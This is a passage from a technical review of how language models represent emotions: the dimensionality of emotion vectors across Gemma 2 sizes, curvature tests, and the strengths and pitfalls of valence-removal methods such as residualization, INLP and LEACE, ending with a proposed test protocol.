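The TwoNN estimate for the Gemma 2 emotion vectors is about 4.3 at every model size. Hollowell preregistered most of the study's comparisons, but not the participation ratio or TwoNN, and gives no error bars for either. TwoNN's assumptions don't hold exactly here. If they did, the standard error with 171 points would be 4.3/√171, or about 0.3, which would rule out two dimensions. But the list is full of near-synonyms, such as "afraid" and "scared", whose vectors have a cosine of .987 in the base 27B model. TwoNN uses only the smallest distances, where sampling noise matters most, and noise pushes the estimate up, so the true local dimension could well be lower than 4.3.

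The change with model size is more certain. From 2B to 27B, PC1's share fell by 4.9 points in the base models and 4.6 in the tuned ones, although Hollowell had predicted a rise. Resampling the stories moves the share by only about a tenth of a point. Size may not be the cause, since Google trained the 27B model from scratch but trained the two smaller ones to imitate a larger model (distillation).

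A more even spread does not necessarily mean that a model distinguishes emotions better. Zhang and Zhong (2025) found that probes for seven classes separated emotions better in larger Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, so Hollowell ran a similar test on all 171 emotions, using a classifier that assigned each held-out story to the emotion with the nearest average. From 2B to 27B, the participation ratio rose by about 1.4, but accuracy rose by only 1.10 points in the base models and fell by 0.33 points in the tuned ones.

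### Do the extra dimensions recur in other models?

Dimensions that exist in only one model could be accidents of its training. Hollowell tested for this by mapping the emotion vectors of one Gemma 2 model into another. The map can rotate or reflect the whole set of vectors and rescale it by one factor, but it can't stretch one direction or move one emotion independently of the rest.

Hollowell divided the 171 emotions at random into five groups, fitted the map on four of them, and used it to predict the vectors in the fifth. A prediction counts as correct if the nearest of all 171 vectors in the target model belongs to the same emotion. Every prediction from the base 2B model to the base 27B model was correct. For example, the predicted vector for "afraid" was closer to the actual vector for "afraid" than to the one for its near-duplicate "scared". Across all fifteen pairs of models, each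 mapped in one direction, 2,564 of 2,565 predictions were correct. Hollowell also shuffled which vector belonged to which emotion 10,000 times, and none of the shuffles did as well.

The valence–arousal plane might be responsible for this success, so Hollowell projected the PC1–PC2 plane out of both models and repeated the test. The map still placed 165 of the 171 emotions correctly. Another check kept the leading components and discarded the rest, by cutting the source vectors down to their first few components:

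| Components kept | Median rank of the correct emotion | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | – |
| 10 | 1 | 74% |
| 40 | – | 99% |

Hollowell set eight checks in advance, and only one of them, keeping fewer than ten components, changed the median rank. Changing the layer, skipping the cleaning step, and leaving out a whole family of related emotions when fitting the map all left it at 1.

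A median rank of 17 is much better than chance, which would give about 86. Two components narrow the 171 candidates to those near the correct emotion, but seldom identify it exactly. The test is slightly biased against them, though, because Hollowell reduced only the source vectors to two components. Predictions confined to a plane had to match full vectors in the target model, which is difficult for an emotion whose vector lies mostly outside the plane.

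All six models read the same stories, so their vectors could agree partly because of recurring story details, such as an attic in every nostalgic story. To test this, Hollowell built the source vectors from 50 of the story topics and the target vectors from the other 50. The share of correct predictions was 87% to 92%, compared with 92% to 97% when the two halves were random samples of stories. Some of the finest distinctions seem to depend on the topics, but most remain when the topics differ.

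The six models also share a tokenizer and training data, so the result may not extend to other families. The extra dimensions are reproducible, but the result doesn't establish that they concern emotion, and a good part of them could reflect vocabulary. A bag-of-words baseline, which only counts the words in each story, matched emotions across the two sets of topics about as well. The map also placed every held-out emotion correctly, for every pair of models in both directions, when the vectors were built from the models' embedding tables, before any layer runs.

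### Why short lists of emotions look flatter

Some studies report that two components carry far more than 41% of the variance. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave a very small open model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, coding tasks that are impossible to solve honestly. Usman followed each first attempt with a message in one of eight tones: calm, pressure, urgency, the wish for approval, shame, curiosity, encouragement or threat. Usman then averaged the model's final-layer activations for each tone and subtracted the calm average from the other seven to get seven vectors. PC1 carried 59.5% of their variance and PC2 16.8%, or 76.3% together.

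Seven vectors can vary along only a few dimensions. Once centred, they span at most six, so two components would carry a third of the variance even if the vectors varied equally along all six. Two of the seven, approval and urgency, were also nearly identical (cosine .957), so the set is effectively smaller still. Usman calls the analysis exploratory, and seven vectors are too few for it to be much more than that.

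An older study, Hu and Flaxman's *Multimodal Sentiment Analysis To Explore the Structure of Emotions* (2018), falls in between. They trained a network on the text and images of Tumblr posts to predict which of 15 emotion tags the user had attached. When they analysed the probabilities the network assigned to the tags, the first three components carried 28.8%, 16.4% and 14.6% of the variance, which they took as evidence against a simple two-factor model. The 15 probabilities must add up to 1, so they can vary in at most 14 dimensions.

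The table sets each result beside the share that two components would have if the variance were equal in every available dimension.

| Source | Available dimensions | PC1 + PC2 | Share with no structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usman | 6 | 76% | 33% |
| Hu and Flaxman | 14 | 45% | 14% |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | 170 | 41% | 1.2% |

A share of variance means little without the number of emotions measured. Usman's two components carry about 2.3 times the variance they would if it were spread equally across all dimensions, and Claude's carry about 35 times. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the structure in Claude's vectors, because a list with many near-synonyms could never vary equally in 170 dimensions. Still, Claude's longer list gives better evidence both that there are a few dominant axes and that they leave a great deal out.

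### Could the emotions lie on a curved surface?

Someone who thinks the geometry reduces to valence and arousal can reasonably answer most of this by pointing out that the emotion vectors may lie on a curved surface. Two numbers would still locate every point on it, as they do on the rolled-up map in the first section.

In the simplest case, a single number determines each emotion's position. Suppose five emotions have valences v of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the model places each at (v, v²), giving the points (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4). The second coordinate could be arousal, since intensely pleasant and intensely unpleasant feelings both tend to be arousing. The variance is 2 along the first axis and 2.8 along the second, so the participation ratio is 4.8² / (2² + 2.8²), or 1.95. By that measure the emotions use about two dimensions, even though v determines both coordinates.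 The coordinates are also uncorrelated, so a linear regression on v would explain none of the variance in v².

A surface whose coordinates include valence (v), arousal (a), v², a² and va can fill five linear dimensions, and cubic terms add four more. A participation ratio of 8 is therefore arithmetically compatible with emotion vectors that valence and arousal determine completely. In that case, the variance claim from the first section would fail, but the identity claim would hold.

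The mapping experiments don't rule this out. A rigid map can't bend a plane into a curved surface, so it was bound to lose information when Hollowell kept only two components. If the surface is curved, removing the leading plane doesn't remove all the information about valence and arousal. In the five-point example, v² remains after v is removed, and it still distinguishes 2 from 1, though not 2 from −2.

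TwoNN gives some evidence that the emotion vectors do not lie on a curved two-dimensional surface. A small patch of any smooth surface is nearly flat, so TwoNN should give an estimate of about 2 for such a surface, even if it curves over larger distances. The estimate for Gemma 2 is about twice that. Noise might explain part of the difference. A surface that bends sharply between neighboring emotions might too, but such a crumpled surface would not be a very useful summary of the emotions.

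In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber looked directly for curvature. They asked Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B to name the emotion in Reddit comments from GoEmotions, and kept the activations for comments that the model labelled correctly. That left 20 categories for Gemma and 16 for Mistral, including "neutral". For each pair of categories, they trained a classifier to tell the activations apart and used its accuracy as the distance between the two categories.

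From these distances, Choi and Weber obtained a participation ratio of about 17 for Gemma and 9 to 14 for Mistral. Hollowell's ratio for the same size of Gemma is under 8, despite covering more than eight times as many emotions. The discrepancy probably comes from the distances. In Gemma, the classifiers averaged over 90% accuracy at every layer, so most pairs of emotions are almost equally far apart. Equidistant points spread evenly over one fewer dimension than there are points, so 20 of them have a participation ratio of 19. A ratio of 17 therefore mostly reflects the classifiers' high accuracy on every pair. Choi and Weber attribute the even spread to noise and variation unrelated to the task, and don't treat it as a count of emotional dimensions.

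Choi and Weber tested for curvature by comparing two ways of mapping the emotions. Classical scaling reproduces the straight-line distances as closely as possible. Isomap links each emotion to its nearest neighbours and bases the map on distances along those links, which flattens a curved surface much as one unrolls a poster. They scored each map from 0 to 1 on how well it preserved the true neighbours. With one dimension, Isomap scored clearly higher, by a median of .161 in Gemma and .127 in Mistral. With two or more dimensions, the scores generally differed by less than .03 in either direction.

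The one-dimensional gain comes from a V shape, with neutral at the point and the pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms, much as in the (v, v²) example. Isomap straightens the V into a line from unpleasant to pleasant. But this bend lies inside the valence–arousal plane. Choi and Weber got a similar line when they ran Isomap on human ratings of valence and arousal alone. Straightening the V could therefore reduce two dimensions to one, but it doesn't explain variance outside the plane.

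If the emotions lay on a two-dimensional surface that curved through seven or eight dimensions, Isomap should have produced a much better two-dimensional map than classical scaling. Its maps were slightly worse on average, by .001 in Gemma and .024 in Mistral.

Choi and Weber also divided the distances along the links by the straight-line distances. The middle 80% of these ratios ran from 1.00 to 1.80 in Gemma and from 0.80 to 1.42 in Mistral. A path along a surface can't be shorter than the straight line, so the ratios below 1 show that a fair amount of this spread is estimation error. Choi and Weber describe the emotion spaces as "almost Euclidean", with modest curvature that doesn't make linear methods useless. They also found the same V in Llama 3 70B.

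This makes the curved surface less likely, but 16 or 20 points with nearly equal distances between them are a poor sample of a surface. Goodfire's *The Shape of Stories Inside Neural Networks* also describes emotions as lying on a curved structure, but its two-dimensional fit uses a model's scores for only six emotions. The 171 Gemma vectors, which Hollowell has released, would allow a better test. One could predict each later component from valence, arousal, their squares and their product, and score the predictions on emotions left out of the fit. Good predictions would mean that the extra dimensions come from curvature. If the predictions failed, either the curvature is more complicated or the vectors contain something besides valence and arousal.

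### What happens when training forces emotions into a circle

*Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?* (Yamauchi and Aizawa, 2026) examines what a language model would lose if its emotions lay on Russell's circle. Yamauchi and Aizawa placed 12 emotions at equal intervals around a circle, added one new transformer block to each model, and trained the block with different objectives. A separating objective pushes texts with different emotions as far apart as possible. A circular objective gives every pair of texts a target similarity equal to the cosine of the angle between their emotions on the circle.

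The table shows two scores, averaged over four datasets, for versions with an ordinary transformer block. The first score measures how well automatic clustering of the texts recovers the 12 emotions, where 1 is perfect. The second measures how strongly the distances between emotions correlate with distances on the circle, with an extra penalty for crossing from pleasant to unpleasant.

| Model | Training | Recovery of emotions | Match with the circle |
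|---|---|---|---|
| mE5 | none | .342 | .574 |
| | separating | .760 | .317 |
| | circular | .717 | .757 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | none | .495 | .522 |
| | separating | .756 | .305 |
| | circular | .643 | .747 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | none | .094 | .217 |
| | separating | .725 | .358 |
| | circular | .579 | .728 |

Arranging the emotions in a circle lowers accuracy in all three models, though not by much in mE5. Yamauchi and Aizawa retrained all of mE5 but only the added block in the other two, so the small loss may mean that a fully retrained model can fit 12 emotions into a plane and stay nearly as accurate. The circular arrangement has the advantage of keeping its accuracy in mE5 when only a few principal components remain, and with few emotion labels it does about as well as the separating arrangement. It does worse when there are many labels or many dimensions available.

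Twelve emotions spaced evenly on a circle are 30 degrees from their neighbours, but in a space with enough dimensions, all 12 can be about 90 degrees from one another. With 171 emotions, neighbours on a circle would be just over 2 degrees apart, while a space with thousands of dimensions can still keep every pair at right angles.

This gives a reason to expect more than two dimensions, though it doesn't measure how an ordinary model arranges emotions, and real emotion vectors are far from mutually perpendicular, as "afraid" and "scared" show. Training mE5 and Qwen3-Embedding-4B only to tell emotions apart greatly improved recovery of the emotions but made the match with the circle worse than it was before any training. The features that distinguish emotional texts are evidently not confined to the plane, and training on text should encourage a model to use them.

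## How is valence removed, and when does the removal mislead?

More than half of the variance between emotion vectors lies outside their two largest components, but that doesn't by itself show that the other directions help to tell emotions apart. We can test whether they do by removing valence from the vectors and seeing which emotions we can still distinguish. This test can mislead if some valence remains, because it is easy to mistake for a new property of emotions, or if removing too much hides real differences between them.

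### Subtracting what the ratings predict

The simplest method is residualization. Suppose each emotion i has a vector xᵢ and a valence rating yᵢ, both measured from their averages over the list. A linear regression predicts the vectors from the ratings, and the residuals are whatever it fails to predict:

c = Σ yᵢxᵢ / Σ yᵢ²

xᵢ′ = xᵢ − yᵢc

Here c is the average change in the emotion vectors per unit of rated valence. After the subtraction, no coordinate of the vectors correlates with the valence ratings. Regressing on the valence and arousal ratings together removes arousal too. Adding the ratings' squares and product to the regression also removes simple curved relationships, such as the (v, v²) one.

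After residualization, the vectors can still vary along c, but that variation is uncorrelated with the ratings. If "devastated" lies much further toward the unpleasant end than its mildly pleasant rating predicts, its residual keeps the whole discrepancy. The method also requires a rating for every item, so researchers can't use it on unrated text.

### Projecting valence out of the activations

Subspace ablation does delete a direction. If v is a valence direction of length 1 and h is an activation, then

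h′ = h − (h·v)v

Valence can be removed from an activation h by subtracting (h·v)v, where v is a unit vector along the valence direction. The product h·v is the position of h along v, so every activation ends up at zero on that axis. Deleting a plane requires subtracting the corresponding term for a second direction at right angles to the first. The method works on any text and can be applied while the model is running. But it removes everything that varies along v, whether or not it concerns valence.

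One projection may not be enough, because other directions can carry information about valence too. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats the step. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the unwanted property, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and trains a new classifier on what is left, continuing until the classifiers do no better than guessing. After ten rounds on word vectors, a classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell to 54.4%, while projecting out ten hand-picked directions, such as "woman" minus "man", left it at 80.7%.

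A small example adapted from *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) shows why a single round of removal can fail. Four emotions cover the four combinations of pleasantness z and an unrelated property s, each of which is either +1 or −1. The model stores s in its first coordinate and s + z in its second.

| z | s | Original | Best predictor projected out | Covariance direction projected out | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
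| +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | +1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| +1 | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The second coordinate minus the first equals z exactly, so that difference is the best predictor of pleasantness. Projecting it out still leaves positions that correlate with z at .45. A second round of INLP would remove the rest of z, but it would also remove s, because only one dimension remains after the first round.

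The covariance direction, which is the direction of c in the regression above, is a better one to delete. Here it is the second coordinate, since the first has no correlation with z. Projecting it out removes z in one step and keeps s. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found the same advantage in real word vectors. One projection along the difference between two group averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours.

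LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, goes one step further. In the example it replaces s + z with s instead of deleting the coordinate, which halves the average squared change. For a single rating, its formula comes down to

h′ = h − v̂(h)k, with k = Cov(h, v̂) / Var(v̂)

where v̂(h) is the valence that a linear regression predicts from h, measured from its average. This is residualization with predicted valence in place of rated valence, so it works on unrated text. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other linear method removes all correlation with the property while changing the activations less.

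They also prove that, for a property with categories such as pleasant and unpleasant, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess once the correlation is removed, when scored by a standard loss such as cross-entropy. For numerical ratings, the guarantee covers only linear regression with squared error.

LEACE can also overfit when there is too little data. With only 171 emotion vectors of several thousand numbers each, the regression matches the rated valence of those emotions exactly but may be wrong for everything else. Fitting on individual stories helps, although there are still only as many different ratings as emotions.

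### Comparing distances instead of vectors

Partial correlation leaves the vectors alone and works with the distances between them. A list of 171 emotions has 14,535 pairs. For each pair, one records the distance between the vectors (M), the difference in valence (V), and a third measure, such as how different people judge the two emotions to be (H). Then

r(M,H | V) = [r(M,H) − r(M,V) r(H,V)] / √[(1 − r(M,V)²)(1 − r(H,V)²)]

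Suppose the model's distances correlate at .60 with the human judgements and at .70 with the valence gaps, while the judgements correlate at .60 with the valence gaps. The partial correlation between the distances and the judgements, controlling for valence gaps, is .32, so they share something besides valence. This may just be arousal, unless one also controls for arousal gaps. The method also gives only one number for the whole list, so it doesn't show which emotions differ.

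Squared distances suit this calculation better than plain ones because they add. If two emotions are 3 apart in valence and 4 apart in everything else, their total distance is 5, and 9 + 16 = 25. The 14,535 pairs are also far from independent, because each emotion appears in 170 of them, so a fair significance test shuffles the emotions rather than the pairs.

### Which direction is valence?

Computing PC1 requires no pleasantness ratings, but PC1 represents valence only if the listed emotions differ most in valence. Even in Claude, a third of PC1's variance has no linear relation to rated pleasantness, and projecting out PC1 removes that third too.

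Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, wrote roughly 50 passages for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, averaged a model's activations for each category, and took PC1, the direction along which the nine averages varied most. In Llama 3 8B, positions along PC1 separated positive from negative film-review sentences with an AUC of .772. The AUC is the chance that a random positive sentence scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing would give .5. A direction trained on 6,920 labelled sentences reached .828.

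The recipe requires few resources but fails easily. With the nine emotion words in place of the passages, the AUC was .50, which is chance. When Radwan applied the recipe to a model of brain recordings, the AUC was .512. Joy and fear fell on the same side of the axis, so it looked more like arousal than valence.

A third option is the average of some pleasant emotions minus the average of some unpleasant ones. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) built such a direction for two small Qwen2.5 models by subtracting the average of sadness, anger, fear and disgust from that of joy, love, excitement and gratitude. They compared it with a sentiment direction from texts that people had labelled positive or negative. The cosine between the two was only .04 to .23, but it rose to between .55 and .72 when they first projected out the largest component of neutral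 text. That component carried over 99% of the neutral variance and had obscured the emotional difference.

The cleaning also strengthened the direction's effect when it was used to steer the smaller model on tweets. The cleaned direction shifted the model's preference for the answer "positive" by .393. The uncleaned direction shifted it by .112, less than the strongest of 50 random directions (.187).

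The fourth option is the ridge regression of Sun and colleagues, whose axis matched the ratings more closely than PC1 did. But ridge regression fits the best predictor, which can be the wrong direction to delete, as the four-emotion example shows. A stronger ridge penalty moves the fitted direction closer to the covariance direction, but for removal, using the covariance direction itself or LEACE is simpler. With equally many emotions rated +1 and −1, the covariance direction is the same as the positive-minus-negative difference.

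### A direction that is nearly right

If the estimated valence direction has a cosine of .9 with the true one (an angle of 26 degrees), projecting it out removes .9² = 81% of the variance due to valence and leaves 19%. The remainder is about 10% at a cosine of .95 and 2% at .99.

In the first section's invented example, the variance was 16 for valence and 1 for a third axis that determines the choice between a threat and an apology. The 19% of the valence variance that remains is then about 3, three times the variance of the axis the researcher hopes to find. This remainder would be the largest component after arousal, with pleasant emotions at one end and unpleasant ones at the other. Measuring along the estimated direction would not reveal the mistake, because the removal sets every value along that direction to zero.

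Errors of this size are realistic. Sun and colleagues fitted valence axes to the models' own ratings and to human ratings, and the cosines between the two were above .90, so removing one axis could leave up to 19% of the variance along the other. For the arousal axes, the lower bound on the cosine was .65, so up to 58% could remain. If the sentiment direction were the true valence direction, the cosines of .55 to .72 in the Qwen2.5 models would leave between 49% and 70%. It probably isn't exactly, because a favourable review is not the same as a pleasant feeling.

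### Ratings that contain errors

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at .49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the correlation (−.02), but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt only lowered it to .33. The ratings had a reliability of .40, so 40% of their variance reflected the real temperature. A spurious correlation remained after controlling for the ratings in 92% of 10,000 simulations.

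Valence ratings, like the heat ratings, contain measurement error. If their reliability is ρ and the vectors contain the true valence, residualizing the vectors on the ratings leaves a share 1 − ρ of the valence variance. The remainder correlates with true valence at √(1 − ρ), even though its correlation with the ratings is exactly zero. At a reliability of .80, 20% of the variance remains and the correlation with true valence is .45.

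A longer list of emotions doesn't solve this, because more data makes the leftover valence easier to detect and report as something else. In Westfall and Yarkoni's examples with a reliability of .80, the false-positive rate rises from 7% with 30 cases to 25% with 30,000, even though the correlations in the larger sample are much weaker.

Averaging two independent lists of ratings, each with a reliability of .80, raises the reliability to .89 and lowers the leftover valence from 20% to 11%. Westfall and Yarkoni also recommend including measurement error in the statistical model and repeating the analysis for a range of assumed reliabilities. A difference that appears only when one assumes nearly perfect ratings is probably leftover valence.

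Projection is less vulnerable to this problem. Residualization subtracts a different amount from each emotion, so it needs an accurate rating for each one. Projection uses a covariance direction that pools all the ratings, and random errors don't push that direction consistently one way. With only 45 rated emotions, the errors still tilt the direction somewhat, and the cosine calculation gives the effect of that tilt on the projection.

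### Valence that linear methods miss

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on their word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender dropped from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, did no better than chance on the same vectors. One failed nonlinear probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone.

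Even when pleasant and unpleasant texts have the same average on an axis, a simple threshold on that axis can still separate most of them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point. Suppose nine of ten pleasant texts are at +1 and the tenth is at −9, while nine of ten unpleasant texts are at −1 and the tenth is at +9. Both averages are zero, so the axis has zero correlation with valence. Yet the AUC is .81, and classifying texts above zero as pleasant and those below as unpleasant is right 90% of the time.

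Valence can also survive removal in part of the data. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender may be undetectable across a whole set of biographies but detectable in those of nurses. Similarly, valence might be undetectable across 171 emotions but still help separate unpleasant, aroused ones, such as anger and fear, from each other.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) describes a nonlinear removal method that trains a neural network to detect the property, then uses the network's gradients to move each vector to a point where the network can't classify it. But Belrose and colleagues note that earlier nonlinear methods failed against classifiers of a different kind from those they were designed to defeat, and suspect that no practical method can stop every nonlinear classifier without damaging the data. For emotion vectors, removing the squares and the product of valence and arousal is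 a partial remedy that takes little computation.

### Taking away too much

Removing valence also removes whatever correlates with it, and dominance is the main casualty. How much is lost depends on the ratings. In the 1977 ratings, dominance and valence correlate at .40, so a regression on valence removes 16% of the variance in dominance. In the word-vector coordinates from *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, the correlation is .96 and the loss is 92%. The regression there predicts dominance as .91 times valence, minus .002:

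| Emotion | Valence | Arousal | Dominance | Dominance left after removing valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| anger | −.45 | .26 | −.35 | .06 |
| fear | −.44 | .29 | −.44 | −.04 |
| disgust | −.33 | .07 | −.26 | .04 |
| sadness | −.20 | −.14 | −.30 | −.12 |
| love | .59 | .04 | .40 | −.13 |

Love starts with one of the highest dominance values but ends up below fear in the last column. It has less dominance than its very high valence predicts, which is different from feeling powerless. The gap between anger and fear remains because the two have almost the same valence.

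A positive result after removal is therefore more informative than a negative one. If two emotions remain distinct after valence has been successfully removed, linear valence can't explain the difference. If they become indistinguishable, they may have differed in valence, or in dominance that was removed along with it. SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE, removes one property while preserving the covariance with another, so it could in principle protect dominance. But dominance and valence correlate at .96, so SPLINCE could preserve very little of dominance that is separate from valence.

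Subtracting a baseline can remove valence unintentionally. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a "pain" direction in 25 open models by subtracting the average of several control categories, which included fear and other negative emotions. The resulting direction had a cosine of .12 with fear and .21 with negative emotion, so pain looked almost unrelated to either. Measuring all directions from neutral text instead raised the cosines to .58 and .77. Both sets of numbers are correct, but the first is lower because subtracting the controls removed most of what pain shares with other unpleasant states. Subtracting the average of all 171 emotions has a similar effect on Claude's emotion vectors.

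INLP can remove far more than its target. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer at a time of BERT, an older language model. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left some of that information, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so the choice of method changes which layer appears to depend most on part of speech. Removing too much is an even greater risk with emotion vectors, because they span far fewer dimensions.

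### Controls for a removal test

Deleting almost anything from a network does some harm, so the usual control deletes a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Khan and colleagues show that this control is too weak. Deleting the seven-dimensional space spanned by their eight emotion vectors lowered accuracy at classifying tweets by 9.33 points in the smaller model and 9.67 in the larger one, while deleting random seven-dimensional subspaces lowered it by 0.78 and 0.46 points. But deleting the emotion space also removed more of the activations' squared length, 4.66% and 8.10%, compared with 0.77% and 0.35% for the random subspaces.

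To make the comparison fairer, they deleted only a fraction β of the emotion space:

h′ = h − βQQᵀh

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the space. For each text, the team chose β so that deleting the emotion space and deleting a random space changed the activations by the same amount. Deleting the emotion space then lowered scores by 2.39 and 1.10 points more than deleting random spaces did. On film reviews the extra drops were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests.

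A random direction is a poor control even when matched for size, because most random directions carry little information. A stricter control deletes random combinations of the emotion vectors that correlate only weakly with valence. If this blurs the distinction between anger and fear as much as removing valence does, the loss has little to do with valence.

Any test also needs to check that valence is gone by training a new probe on the altered activations. Radwan projected the nine-centroid axis out of every layer and then tested a sentiment classifier trained on the unaltered activations. In Llama 3 8B, its accuracy fell from 88.0% to 82.5%, so much of the sentiment information clearly survived. In Qwen3-8B, it fell from 87.6% to 50.5%, which is chance, but the classifier may have relied on the deleted direction, and a new one might find sentiment elsewhere.

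The probe also needs emotions that were not used to fit the removal. On the fitted emotions, the correlation between ratings and residuals is zero by construction. If those emotions are split into training and test sets afterwards, the two sets' covariances with valence add up to zero, so any valence signal in the training set is reversed in the test set. The probe then scores below chance, which looks like very thorough removal but is an artifact of the fit.

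The last comparison is with a classifier that receives only valence and arousal. These must be each text's own positions on the two axes, because human ratings of the text's label would let the classifier identify every emotion perfectly, since each emotion word has a unique pair of ratings. For the same reason, one shouldn't residualize individual texts using their labels' ratings, since the subtraction would encode each text's label in its residual.

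### A protocol for anger, fear, sadness and disgust

These four emotions are all unpleasant, but valence and arousal separate some pairs better than others. In the table above, anger and fear are only .03 apart in the valence-arousal plane. Disgust is .22 to .25 from each of the others, and sadness is .47 from anger and .49 from fear. Sadness is set apart mostly by arousal, so it would still be easy to recognize after removing valence alone, and recognizing it would prove very little. A full test could go as follows.

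1. Collect stories about the four emotions and many others, using the same topics for every emotion. Reserve half of the topics for testing, and fix the layer in advance.
2. Fit LEACE to valence, arousal, their squares and their product, using the average of at least two lists of ratings. Leave out the four emotions and near-synonyms such as "furious" and "scared", plus a further set of emotions for checking. Make sure that predicted valence and arousal correlate well with the ratings of the checking set.
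3. Erase all five quantities from the test stories. Train new linear and nonlinear probes for valence and arousal, and test them on the checking set, both overall and among its unpleasant, aroused emotions. If any probe succeeds, improve the removal before going on.
4. Train a flexible classifier for each of the six pairs of emotions, using only the stories' positions on the valence and arousal axes. A flexible classifier matters because the boundary between two emotions may be curved.
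5. Train classifiers for the same six pairs on the original activations, on the erased ones, and on activations from which a control removal has deleted an equally large part that is unrelated to valence and arousal.
6. Add dominance to the erased quantities and repeat the comparison.
7. Repeat everything with the covariance direction in place of LEACE, with each list of ratings separately, and with several assumed reliabilities.

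Anger and fear are the most important pair to test. Suppose they can be told apart in 95% of stories using the original activations, 60% using only the valence and arousal coordinates, and 90% using the activations with valence and arousal erased, where guessing gives 50%. Valence and arousal would then not be enough to identify the two emotions. Incomplete removal would be unlikely to explain the 90% if anger and fear are also close together on the model's own valence and arousal axes, because there would be little difference on those axes to leave behind.

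If accuracy then fell to about 50% after dominance was removed but stayed near 95% after the control removal, valence, arousal and dominance would be enough to distinguish this pair. Comparing disgust with anger could still show that three scales are too few for the whole set, since the two emotions are fairly close on all three.

If the activations after erasure still separated sadness from fear but not anger from fear, the most likely explanation would be that the erasure had missed some arousal information. If they separated no pair, the control removal would show whether the erasure had destroyed too much.

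## What still separates emotions once valence is removed?

No published study appears to have run the full protocol on anger, fear, sadness and disgust, or even a simple version in which a classifier names emotions before and after researchers erase valence. Most ablations delete too much to answer the question. Khan and colleagues deleted the whole space spanned by their eight emotion vectors. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* did the same with six vectors, which hurt emotion recognition much more than deleting a random space of equal size. Both deletions removed valence together with everything else in the emotion space, so they can't show what separates emotions without valence.

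In the closest thing to a direct test, Hollowell projected out the PC1–PC2 plane and still matched 165 of 171 emotions when mapping between two Gemma 2 models. But those components match valence and arousal only partly, and the test doesn't show what the remaining differences are. Narrower studies remove valence, or something close to it, and examine one or two of the differences that remain.

### Pain compared with other unpleasant states

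Tagliabue and colleagues wanted a direction for pain that was not just a direction for unpleasantness. They define pain broadly, to include physical injury, grief, humiliation, being forced to act against one's values, and repeated failure. Their main dataset has 200 sentences in ten categories, five painful and five not. Each control category shares something with pain:

- fear, meaning a threat without harm
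- negative emotion, mainly anger and disgust
- a bad state of the world, such as taxes or decay
- a harmless bodily sensation, such as a weighted blanket
- a neutral statement, such as a train entering a station.

The team wrote the dataset twice, once with a rigid template in which only a word or two changes between categories, and once in freer language. Every sentence ends with "I feel:", and the team recorded the residual stream at the last token. The pain direction is the average for the painful sentences minus the average for the controls. The team then cleaned it the same way as the Claude vectors, but used the control sentences instead of neutral transcripts.

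The subtraction removes much, but not all, of the unpleasantness. If painful sentences are as unpleasant as the three unpleasant kinds of control, and the other two kinds are neutral, then the controls are on average 60% as unpleasant as the painful sentences. The subtraction would then leave 40% of the unpleasantness in the direction. The cleaning step probably removes much of what remains, since valence is likely to be one of the main ways the controls differ from one another.

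The resulting direction separated painful sentences from controls in all 25 models, which came from five families and had 2 to 72 billion parameters. On held-out sentences, the AUC was .91 to 1.00 (median .98) with the free wording and .85 to .94 with the template. Base models did about as well as tuned ones.

These figures pool the controls, so they don't directly measure how well the direction separates pain from fear. If the five control categories are equally large, the pooled AUC is the average of the five categories' separate AUCs. In a typical model the average is .98, so none of the five can be below .90, and the direction must separate pain from fear well. At the lowest average, .91, one of the five could be as low as .55.

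The cosines show more clearly what happens to the overlap. The earlier example of .12 and .58 for pain and fear belongs to a larger set of comparisons, in which the team changed only the baseline:

| Baseline | Pain and fear | Pain and negative emotion | Pain from the two wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| pain from the controls, the others from neutral text | .12 | .21 | .60 |
| all directions from the pooled controls | .08 | .14 | .80 |
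| all directions from neutral text | .58 | .77 | .92 |

The values in the last row are enough to remove the shared part by hand. Measured from neutral text, fear and negative emotion have a cosine of .66. By the partial-correlation formula, removing the negative-emotion direction from both pain and fear lowers their cosine from .58 to about .15. Pain then keeps 41% of its squared length (1 − .77²), or about 40% if fear is removed too.

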